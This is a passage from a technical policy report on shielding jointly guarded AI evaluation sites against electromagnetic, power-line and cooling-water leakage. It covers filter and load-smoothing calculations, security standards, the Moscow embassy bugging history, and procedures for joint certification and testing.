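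The water inside the pipe also weakens the shielding, because it lets lower frequencies through. Radio waves travel about nine times more slowly in water than in air, so their wavelength is nine times shorter and they fit through a much narrower pipe. An empty pipe 5 cm across blocks everything below about 3.5 GHz. Filling it with water lowers that cutoff to about 400 MHz, so an 800 MHz signal can travel along it. The water absorbs only about a quarter of a decibel per centimetre at 800 MHz, compared with about 10 decibels per centimetre at 5 GHz.

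The remedy is to split the water flow into narrow metal tubes where it crosses the wall. In theory, a bundle of tubes 5 mm wide and 20 cm long would reduce the leakage by more than 100 decibels at either frequency. The pumps would have to work harder to push the water through.

Pipes and cables that serve other parts of the building should go around the room instead of through it. NSTISSC recommends keeping the most sensitive equipment inside the room at least 50 cm from power lines and from any other metal that leads out of the inspectable space. That is hard in a full rack, where the power and coolant connections are within a few centimetres of the processors, so most of the protection has to come from the filters and pipe joints at the wall.

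### What a power filter removes

A power filter lets slow currents through and blocks fast ones. The simplest kind has a coil in line with the cable, which resists rapid changes, and a capacitor between the cable and the metal wall, which gives fast signals an easy path into the shield. Its corner frequency is

f₀ = 1 / (2π√(LC))

where L is the size of the coil and C the size of the capacitor. Well above the corner, the filter takes off about

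A = 40 log₁₀(f / f₀) decibels

A filter made from a 50-microhenry coil and a 20-microfarad capacitor has a corner frequency of about 5,000 Hz. At 100,000 Hz, 20 times higher, it reduces a signal by 40 × log₁₀(20) = 52 decibels. Two such filters in a row reduce it by 104 decibels, which would bring a 1-volt signal down to about 6 millionths of a volt. Mains power at 60 Hz passes through almost unchanged.

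The two filters would deal with the ripple from servers' power supplies, which Sen Gupta and colleagues found at 65,000 to 70,000 Hz. By the formula, the filters reduce signals at those frequencies by roughly 90 decibels. Real filters may do worse because the wiring on either side affects them.

The NSA's specification is stricter, requiring at least 100 decibels of attenuation from 1,000 Hz to 10 GHz. With two simple stages, meeting that at 1,000 Hz would mean lowering the corner frequency to 56 Hz, which is below the 60 Hz of US mains power. Designers therefore have to use more stages, each of which takes up space and gives off heat. The specification also caps the voltage drop at 2%, which limits the size of the coils, and requires the filter to run for ten hours at full load without its case warming by more than 25°C.

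Many commercial filters fall short of that. MIRI say those sold for TEMPEST use typically still let through signals of several thousand hertz. If a filter left 10,000 Hz of bandwidth open, and the signal were 100 times as strong as the noise, each cable could carry at most about 67 kilobits per second. MIRI count 64 power cables for eight racks. Ordinary servers would leak far less, since their power supplies are not built to send messages. But normal changes in load also fall within that band, and no filter can remove the slowest of them.

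Suppose the machines' power use rises and falls ten times a second. The current is then a 60 Hz wave whose height changes at that rate, which is mathematically the same as a steady 60 Hz wave plus two weaker ones at 50 and 70 Hz. To hide this pattern, a filter would have to block 50 and 70 Hz while passing hundreds of amps at 60 Hz. For the once-a-second cycle of a training run, the extra waves are at 59 and 61 Hz. Even with a perfect filter on the power feed, a host could therefore still see when a round of tests starts, how long a large batch takes and, if only a few machines are working, perhaps the length of an answer.

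### Keeping the load constant

The only way to hide these changes is to make the site draw the same power whatever the machines are doing. Suppose a rack drops from 120 kilowatts to 60 for ten seconds. A battery inside the guarded area can charge at 60 kilowatts during the dip, so the feed still shows 120. The energy it has to absorb is

60 kW × 10 s = 600 kJ ≈ 0.17 kWh

That is very little energy, but the battery also has to absorb it quickly. A battery that takes 20 minutes to charge fully must hold at least 20 kilowatt-hours to absorb 60 kilowatts, which is about 120 times the energy of the dip. Large capacitors charge much faster and suit short dips better. Either device must be kept partly charged so that it can absorb power in a dip and supply extra power in a burst. If eight racks dip together, it must absorb 1.3 kilowatt-hours at 480 kilowatts.

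Companies are already smoothing the load of AI racks to protect the grid. The power supplies in NVIDIA's GB300 racks, which came out in 2025, contain capacitors that store about 65 joules for each GPU. The total for 72 GPUs is 4.7 kilojoules, enough to cover a 60-kilowatt dip for less than a tenth of a second. The GPUs can also keep drawing power for a while after their work stops, so that the load falls gradually. These features should blur the quickest changes, but covering the ten-second dip would take over 100 times as much storage. Majumder and colleagues found that scheduling other work in the gaps leaves the quick changes in place, so it can't replace smoothing.

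Longer dips soon exceed what a battery can cover. If most of the GPUs at a 1-megawatt site go idle together, covering an 800-kilowatt drop for ten minutes takes 133 kilowatt-hours of storage.

Double-conversion uninterruptible power supplies turn the incoming AC into DC and then back into AC, with a battery in between, so the ripple from individual servers has no direct path to the feed. But an ordinary unit of this kind still draws more from the grid almost as soon as the racks do. To hide the load, engineers would have to reprogram the unit to draw constant power and let the battery make up the difference.

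A motor-generator replaces the electrical connection with a mechanical one. A motor on the host's side turns a generator on the guarded side, and if the shaft between them is an insulator, no current can cross. A heavy flywheel on the shaft smooths out short changes in power draw. A two-tonne steel disc about 1.2 metres across, spinning 1,800 times a minute, can absorb the 600 kilojoules from the ten-second dip while speeding up by about 5%. The motor's controls have to let the speed drift, because correcting it at once would pass the dip on to the feed.

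NSTISSC's 1995 guidance already covers rotating power supplies, along with filters and isolation transformers. A motor-generator takes up a lot of space, though, and its noise and vibration would need separate treatment.

**Constant dummy load.** The electric heater already suggested for steadying the cooling water is also the simplest way to hide changes in power use that last minutes or hours. Unlike a battery, it can hide the total energy the machines use, because the host sees only the power level the two sides have chosen. A practical site would probably use capacitors for the first fraction of a second, batteries for the next few minutes and heaters after that.

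All of this equipment will make small errors. If it cancels 99% of a 60-kilowatt dip, 600 watts still show up on the feed. That is a 40-decibel reduction, far less than the metal room achieves against radio waves. The two sides could add random changes of a few kilowatts, which should hide what is left of a single dip. But if the same pattern repeats thousands of times, the host can average out the random changes.

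### How much leakage each secret can tolerate

A shield never reduces leakage to zero, so the two sides have to decide how much to accept, depending on what they are protecting. MIRI's design allows a few kilobits per second because it is meant to stop a state from using AI chips for undeclared work, which needs a much higher data rate. At 5 kilobits per second, copying a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would take more than three years.

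The same rate would be disastrous for test questions. The set of 1,000 items from earlier comes to 3.4 million bits, so leaking all of it would take

3,400,000 ÷ 5,000 = 680 seconds

or about 11 minutes. A small adapter on a public model would not last long either:

| Secret | Size in bits | Time to leak at 5 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|
| A trillion 8-bit weights | 8 trillion | 51 years |
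| Ten million 16-bit adapter weights | 160 million | 9 hours |
| 1,000 test items, word for word | 3.4 million | 11 minutes |
| Which of 1,000 known questions each item is | 10,000 | 2 seconds |

A test site therefore needs much better shielding than a site that only has to rule out undeclared computing. How much better? The worst case worked out earlier was a 200 MHz band in which the signal has a hundredth of the power of the noise. Without a shield, the ceiling is 2.9 million bits per second. When the signal is this weak, every further 10 decibels of shielding cuts the ceiling to about a tenth:

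| Shielding | Ceiling (bits per second) | 1,000 test items | One question from a list of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 million | 1.2 seconds | Almost at once |
| 30 dB | 2,900 | 20 minutes | 0.003 seconds |
| 50 dB, a new foil room | 29 | 33 hours | A third of a second |
| 100 dB, a room to NSA 94-106 | 0.0003 | 370 years | 10 hours |

The ICD 705 room that In Compliance Magazine describes had to provide 10 to 30 decibels of shielding, depending on the frequency. In this worst case, even a foil room would be too weak for an evaluation lasting several days. The 100-decibel room still protects well, because a model normally finishes a question in far less than ten hours.

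Weights need much less protection from radio leaks. A trillion 8-bit weights would take about 8,800 years to leak through the foil room, even at the ceiling rate. Kraken's far-field attack needed roughly 11 hours of recording from a metre away to narrow down single weights, and 50 decibels of shielding would raise that to more than 120 years. The test owner therefore has more reason than the model owner to insist on the full NSA specification, unless the model is public and only its adapter is secret.

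These figures are for radio waves only. Once the room is shielded well enough, the power feed is likely to be the weakest point, and adding more steel does not reduce the load changes that remain there.

### What recent security standards ask for

Most security standards for data centres predate these concerns. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* concludes that the most common ones were not designed for sites that train AI. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most specific about emanations among newer proposals for protecting AI from hostile states. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, RAND's term for protection that could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up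 to $1 billion.

They require every area that handles protected models to have:

- walls, floor and ceiling that form a continuous barrier, with soundproofing and no windows unless safety codes demand them;
- shielding against radio waves, under the US government's TEMPEST rules;
- dedicated power conditioning to prevent anyone from analysing the power line;
- wired equipment only, with any wireless parts removed or disabled.

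Racks that process the most sensitive models also need shielded enclosures that meet NSA 94-106. Putting the strictest shielding around the racks may avoid the conflict between acoustic and radio shielding at the door, because the room's door can then block sound while the rack's door blocks radio waves. But all the power and cooling for more than 100 kilowatts then has to pass through the walls of a metal box not much bigger than the rack.

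Thiergart and colleagues leave some of the most important questions open, including whether the racks need the full NSA specification or a reduced one, and how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several protected areas share. They also do not say what the power conditioning has to achieve. A good filter would stop the ripple but let the slow load changes through, so two states adopting this wording should set requirements for both.

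Their main safeguard against theft of the weights is a hardware limit on how much data can leave the machines that hold them, set low enough that copying the weights would take too long to be practical. Thiergart and colleagues note that this works only if the model is much bigger than the outputs that need to leave. Like MIRI's tolerance of a few kilobits per second, the limit does little to protect test questions, which are small enough to leak out under almost any limit.

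RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a strategy for purpose-built SL5 facilities that run finished models, as a test site does. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, uses links that physically carry data in only one direction, and relies on mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. RAND says such facilities could be built today with proven technology, though with fixed software and limited outside connections. A test site could accept those limits fairly easily. But these measures control data on its intended routes, so a test site would also need shielding and filters.

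The US standards agency NIST has so far left this subject to later work. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft that NIST published in July, covers the computing equipment and leaves the building, power and cooling to a separate project. It mentions side-channel attacks between customers who share machines, and notes that the small management processors in servers record temperature, power draw and fan speed. It recommends no protection against emanations, so a state could follow every recommendation in the draft and still have an unfiltered power feed.

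### What the protection might cost

MIRI estimate that an enclosure around eight racks would need about 68 square metres of 1 mm steel sheet, which would cost between $310 and $445 as raw material. Cutting, joining and fitting the sheet costs more. They estimate that a complete set of defences for eight racks would cost about $35,000 to $150,000, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks at $4 million each. They expect power filters to be one of the largest costs, but found the price hard to estimate because manufacturers mostly make them to order by hand.

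Protecting a jointly guarded test site would probably cost a good deal more than MIRI's figures. MIRI assume that factories mass-produce the parts for AI clusters all over the world, and they leave out guards and inspections. They also chose a cheaper enclosure than NSA 94-106 requires, because openings for air, power and fibre are hard to treat to that standard, and they rely on radio jamming to make up the difference. The batteries, heaters and extra electricity needed to keep the load constant would add to the cost. Even so, ten times MIRI's upper figure would be $1.5 million, or about 5% of the price of the eight racks.

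## Building and checking the protections when one side or a neutral host owns the site

Shielding and filters protect a secret only if the people who install them do the work honestly, and at a shared site some of those people may work for a rival. In 1979, for example, the United States began building a new embassy in Moscow with Soviet workers. It stopped construction in August 1985 because Soviet intelligence had put listening devices throughout the structure. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence judged in its *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987) that the devices would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to counter fully.

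The bugging of the US embassy in Moscow was deliberate, whereas the leakage at a test site comes from machines that nobody has tampered with. But a host that supplies the walls could put a receiver inside them, a metre or two from the racks, and record the leakage without touching a machine. In Moscow, the builders had wired the steel reinforcing bars together to form a giant antenna, according to the Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Suspected Embassy Spying for Years* (1987).

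### What went wrong in Moscow

The Soviet Union was building an embassy in Washington at the same time, using American workers, and took far more care. The Senate committee compared the two sites:

| | Soviet embassy in Washington | US embassy in Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Poured on site | Cast elsewhere by Soviet workers, with no American supervision |
| Supervisors | About 30 for 100 workers | 20 to 30 for 600 to 800 workers |
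| Drawings | Rooms marked only as office areas | Nearly every office labelled by name |
| Materials | Inspected on site, with work stopped if in doubt | Inspected less strictly, to keep up the pace |
| Cameras | Many, inside and outside | Soon out of action after various "mishaps" |

American negotiators had accepted some of these terms in 1972. Hyde (1990), then the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, says in *Introduction to 'Embassy Moscow'* that the State Department agreed to Soviet labour partly because it might be cheaper, and because bringing American builders to Moscow would have given the Soviet Union the right to bring its own to Washington. The department then let the Soviet side start building first, and lost most of its leverage when its own project ran into trouble. US intelligence agencies were confident that they could find and disarm any devices. In 1980,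 five years before work stopped, a KGB defector told them that they would not be able to.

The Americans had planned to build secure rooms inside the Soviet shell. In an oral history recorded by ADST, an association that collects American diplomats' memories, a diplomat says they gave up because there was no way to cleanse the building.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012) reports that in December 1991 the head of the KGB gave the US ambassador the plans of the embassy's bugging system, with no conditions. The ambassador replied that people would suspect the KGB head of holding back a quarter of the plans. The United States instead removed the top of the building and added four new floors and a penthouse. The workers had top secret clearance, and armed guards escorted the materials from Finland. The lower floors were used for public business. The embassy opened in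 2000, at a cost of more than $370 million.

The host of an AI test site could not clear itself of suspicion through disclosure either, because a visitor cannot tell whether the disclosure is complete. The eventual repair of the US embassy in Moscow is a better model, in which the visitor treats the host's structure as hostile and builds a clean space from materials the host has never handled. Even then, as Hyde conceded in *Embassy Moscow* (1990), nobody could swear that a rebuilt embassy would be free of every device.

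### What each side could gain as host

A model owner that hosts the test could use leakage to learn the test questions. It can take measurements on the power feed, in the cooling water and in neighbouring rooms, and it can practise on its own copy of the model. It also has little reason to want good shielding, because it already holds the weights and a room with 100 decibels of shielding would mainly protect the other side's questions.

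The site's owner could weaken the protections without any spying equipment, for example by putting off repairs to a door seal or sending builders to drill near the shield. A power cut could drain the batteries that keep the load constant, leaving the next round of tests visible in the power drawn from the feed. The model owner may supply the software that runs the model, including the padding and batching that hide individual questions, so the test owner would have to check that software as well.

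When the test owner hosts, the model's structure and weights are exposed. The test owner chooses the questions, so it could write some that make the model repeat the same calculations and describe this as thorough testing. The agreement should therefore limit repeats and the total number of questions, and software inside the guarded area should enforce those limits.

If leakage from honest equipment were the only concern, the test owner would usually be the better host, because it already knows the questions and a frontier model's weights would take far longer to leak than the questions would. The exception is a public model with a small secret adapter, since only the adapter would have to leak.

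The model owner has a stronger reason to refuse, though. Harack and colleagues point out that a host state can always seize a site by force. If the machines held readable weights in memory, the host would get the whole model. A right to wipe the machines would help only if the wipe finished before anyone reached the racks.

Harack and colleagues also note that one side's secrets may be more sensitive than the other's, for example when a state has to show that a military model follows fairly generic rules. The test questions may then not be very sensitive, so the model owner can host with little risk to the other side. A neutral site makes most sense when both sides' secrets are highly sensitive.

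### Is a neutral host really neutral?

The case for a neutral host rests on the doubtful assumption that it wants neither secret. Almost any government could use a copy of a leading model or a set of expert questions about cyberattacks. A neutral host could do little with its recordings on its own, but it could trade them to one rival or both, and the victim might never find out.

A neutral host also has to keep both rivals' intelligence services out of the building, the substation and the utility companies. Harack and colleagues cite earlier RAND work that found few institutions, if any, could withstand a sustained attack by the most capable services. Most neutral states have much smaller security services than the United States or China.

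International bodies and neutral countries have a mixed record of keeping out foreign intelligence services. In 1985 a US Senate committee published a report on the Soviet presence in the UN Secretariat that dealt with Soviet espionage in the United States. For more than 20 years, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland that sold cipher machines to governments around the world.

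A neutral host's main advantage may be that it can let both rivals guard more of the site. Neither the United States nor China would readily let the other patrol a substation on its territory, but a third country might let them patrol one together. The host should choose the location carefully. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises against putting inspected data centres on sensitive military sites, because inspectors could learn other secrets there. For example, a receiver used to check a wall for leaks would also pick up any military radio nearby.

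### Certification and authentication

Arms-control researchers have long worked on the similar problem of how an inspector can confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how it works. The Los Alamos National Laboratory paper *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) distinguishes certification, in which the warhead's owner makes sure that the measuring equipment will not reveal secrets, from authentication, in which the inspector makes sure that the equipment is genuine and its results are true. The equipment sits behind an information barrier and shows only an agreed fact, such as whether a quantity is above a threshold.

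Each side wants to be the last to examine the equipment in private, because the other could alter it afterwards. MacArthur and colleagues avoid this problem by using duplicate equipment. The two sides design the equipment together, and the warhead's owner certifies several copies. The inspector then picks one at random for the measurement and takes one or more of the others home to examine. Any remaining copies go into storage under joint seal.

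Suppose there are ten copies, and the inspector uses one and takes four apart. If taking a copy apart always reveals an alteration, a cheating owner faces these odds:

| Copies altered | An altered copy goes into use undetected | The inspector finds an altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 11% | 67% |
| 3 | 8% | 83% |
| 5 | 2% | 98% |

Altering more than two copies lowers the chance of success and raises the risk of getting caught. However, MacArthur and colleagues warn that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, and that its practical details are poorly understood.

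Testing the equipment is not enough to rule out hidden features. Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues (2001) explain in *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* that a hidden feature may stay inactive until it receives a trigger, which the other side will not supply during a test. They add that a warhead inspector who cannot establish that the equipment is credible might as well save the money and trust the owner's word.

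Duplicates and random selection carry over well to an AI test for shield panels, filters and measuring instruments, because these parts need not hold either side's secrets. They are harder to apply to the AI machines. In a warhead inspection, one side has the main secret and also controls the building. At an AI site, the same machine holds secrets from both sides, so both have to certify and authenticate it. Each side could take some unused machines home for checking, while the machines chosen for the test stay under joint guard. Neither side could do this with a used machine unless both were sure that it no longer held any weights or questions.

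Authenticating the chips themselves may also be impossible. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from 2026, advises each state to distrust any processor it did not make, even after inspection. In the proposed system, each side checks results on its own processors, and the system releases a result only if both agree. This helps show that a result is correct, but it also puts more machines that handle secrets in the room.

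Authentication does little about unintended leakage, because genuine machines leak too. Taking duplicates home is more useful, because each side can measure them privately with its best instruments and then accept or reject the design without explaining why.

### Why leakage is hard to test together

States keep their limits on emanations secret. US defence contracts can require equipment that meets NSA's TEMPEST test standard. The standard contract clause, DFARS's *Protection Against Compromising Emanations* (2019), lets the government test the equipment again where it is installed. NIST's *TEMPEST certified equipment or system* lists three levels of protection, but the public cannot see the limits. When someone requested 22 TEMPEST documents in 1998, NSA released parts of only two, according to Cryptome (1999), which published them. NSA had removed about half of the test standard.

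American officials therefore could not simply tell their Chinese counterparts what limit the equipment has to meet. Using private laboratories would probably not solve this problem. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on Accreditation of EU TEMPEST Companies* (2012) set rules for approving them, but a laboratory that one bloc trusts with its classified limits is unlikely to satisfy a rival.

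Negotiating new limits could also reveal a side's intelligence capabilities. If one side insists on 90 decibels of shielding where 60 seems ample, the other may conclude that the first side knows how to read very weak signals. A side would reveal even more by bringing its most sensitive receiver to a joint test.

Measuring the leakage creates a further problem, because a receiver that can show that a secret is leaking can also record it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that inspectors could also gather detailed information about a data centre's hardware and its vulnerabilities.

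The United States and the Soviet Union overcame some of the same distrust in nuclear testing. Before they ratified the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1990, they held joint experiments in which each side's experts assessed how the other measured the yield of a nuclear weapon, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017). Unlike AI evaluation hardware, however, the explosions being measured did not contain a copy of the other side's secrets.

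### Tests that give little away

The two sides can avoid much of this by measuring how well the wall blocks signals instead of what leaks through it. Under IEEE 299, a public standard for shielded rooms, the tester puts a transmitter on one side of the wall and a receiver on the other, then compares the reading with one taken without the wall. The AI machines can stay switched off, so the receiver can't record any secrets from them.

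It does not take an exceptional receiver either. Suppose the transmitter sends out 1 watt, the signal loses 30 decibels in the air, and the wall takes off another 100. The receiver gets

1 W × 10⁻³ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10⁻¹³ W

An ordinary laboratory receiver with a 1,000 Hz bandwidth has internal noise of around 10⁻¹⁵ watts, so the signal is about 100 times stronger than the noise. Both sides can use commercial instruments and leave their best ones off-site. They can also agree from the start on 100 decibels of shielding for the whole room, which requires more steel than a carefully negotiated limit but reveals less about what either side can detect.

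A test of the shield should place the transmitter outside and the receiver inside. The wall weakens a signal between the same two antennas equally in both directions, so nobody needs a sensitive receiver outside the shield.

Wall tests do not measure how much the machines emit or what gets through the power feed. ITU-T K.84, from the UN's telecommunications agency, is a public guide to testing equipment for information leaks through unintended emissions. It was not designed for racks of AI servers, so the two sides would have to adapt it.

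The two sides can test the machines while they are running by using a dummy model and dummy questions. A public model of similar size works well because both sides already know its weights, so they can run the leakage test with fixed and random inputs without exposing anything secret. The dummy should run on the same number of GPUs, with the same software and batch sizes, as the real model. Otherwise, the test may miss a leak that appears only in the real evaluation.

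Dummy tests have a serious drawback because they produce labelled recordings of the actual machines in position, which an observer practising at home would lack. The instruments should therefore process the signal internally and show only a pass or fail, like the information barriers used in warhead inspections. MacArthur and colleagues want such equipment to store nothing secret once the power is off and to be designed to prevent stray radio, infrared and acoustic signals.

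Each side can build its own instrument to a shared design and supply spare copies for the other to take apart. A session goes ahead only if both instruments show a pass. Disagreements will happen, and *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* points out that it is not obvious from a technical fault whether someone caused it. A side could also fake faults to send out information, at one bit per fault. The sides should therefore agree in advance how many faults they will tolerate before investigating.

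### A shielded room inside the host's building

If two rivals want to run eight racks in a hall owned by one of them or by a neutral state, they could proceed as follows.

1. **Check the hall.** The host hands over its drawings, and both sides compare them with the building. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar check, borrowed from the International Atomic Energy Agency, to make sure that data centres have no hidden rooms. The two sides also install tamper-evident cameras.

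2. **Build a separate metal room.** It stands on legs, with about a metre of clear space on every side, above and below. Guards can then see all six faces, and no part of the host's structure touches the shield except through the supports. Each side supplies half of the panels, filters and seals, plus spares, and the other side chooses which ones to use and which to take apart. Mixed teams bolt the panels together, so that inspectors can remove one later. The host supplies nothing that the teams cannot see through or open.

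3. **Put the power buffer on the guarded side.** The capacitors, batteries and heaters stand inside the room or in a guarded annex, and the filters sit where the cables cross the shield. The host sees only a constant load. The buffer needs enough stored energy to shut the machines down safely if the host's supply fails, without ever letting their changing load show on the feed.

4. **Control a strip of land around the building.** Patrols from both sides keep the host's instruments out of it. In open air, a signal is 26 decibels weaker at 20 metres than at 1 metre, and 40 decibels weaker at 100 metres. Test & Measurement Tips gives the same three distances for TEMPEST tests. The strip also has to include the rooms above and below the hall, and any part of the substation within reach of the unfiltered cables.

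5. **Test before each session.** With the machines off, both sides test the door, the filters, the pipe openings and a random sample of the seams. They then run the dummy model and look for its pattern in the power feed. The real weights and questions enter the room only after both instruments show a pass.

6. **Keep testing during the session.** A weak transmitter in the clear space sends a steady tone, and a receiver inside sounds an alarm if the tone gets stronger. This would catch a door that someone has failed to close properly. Afterwards, both sides watch the machines being wiped, or destroy the storage.

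Testing every seam in every session would take too long. If the room has 300 test positions and each takes six minutes, a full test lasts 30 hours. Testing 60 positions chosen at random takes six hours but has only a 20% chance of catching one damaged seam. Over ten sessions the chance rises to 89%, but by then the seam may have leaked for weeks. The two sides should therefore run a full test at the start, and again after any repair or building work nearby.

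The power test has a similar weakness, because the host can record for longer than the testers. If the test lasts one hour and the evaluation 50, the host can average 50 times as many readings and detect a pattern about seven times weaker, since √50 ≈ 7. The testers can make up for this by having the dummy model produce load swings seven times as large as the real evaluation's. That works only if the buffer passes the same fraction of each swing regardless of its size, which they would have to check separately.

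### Where the room could still fail

The diplomats in Moscow also planned to build clean rooms inside a hostile structure, and gave up. A test site's task is easier in some respects, because it has to protect a few racks for days or weeks, whereas an embassy has to protect the conversations of a large staff for decades. The test room is also small enough to take apart if either side becomes suspicious. The *System overview* draft estimates that its secure evaluation area might need only three racks, and could therefore have much stricter protection than a whole data centre.

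But the same draft warns that even a few leaked bits could matter in such an area, so a small flaw that the tests miss could still give away a question. Slow changes on the power feed are the most likely to get through, because the buffer has to cancel them actively and a software error could stop it from doing so. A test before the session would not reveal an error that appears only after ten hours of work.

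The host knows the hall, and in a joint design it knows the room too, so it could also build a copy elsewhere and spend months looking for a weakness that the agreed tests don't cover. The visiting side could do the same, and probably should before it brings any secrets to the site, but it would have to guess what is behind the host's walls.

Fear of getting caught deters eavesdropping on leaked signals less than it deters cheating in other parts of arms control. The *System overview* draft relies on this fear to discourage cheating, because a state that alters equipment has to escape detection every time. But a host that records signals in its own substation alters nothing and leaves no trace inside the guarded area. The visitors can inspect the places they are allowed to enter, but they cannot search the rest of the host's territory or find out years later whether someone has reanalysed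 an old recording with better software.
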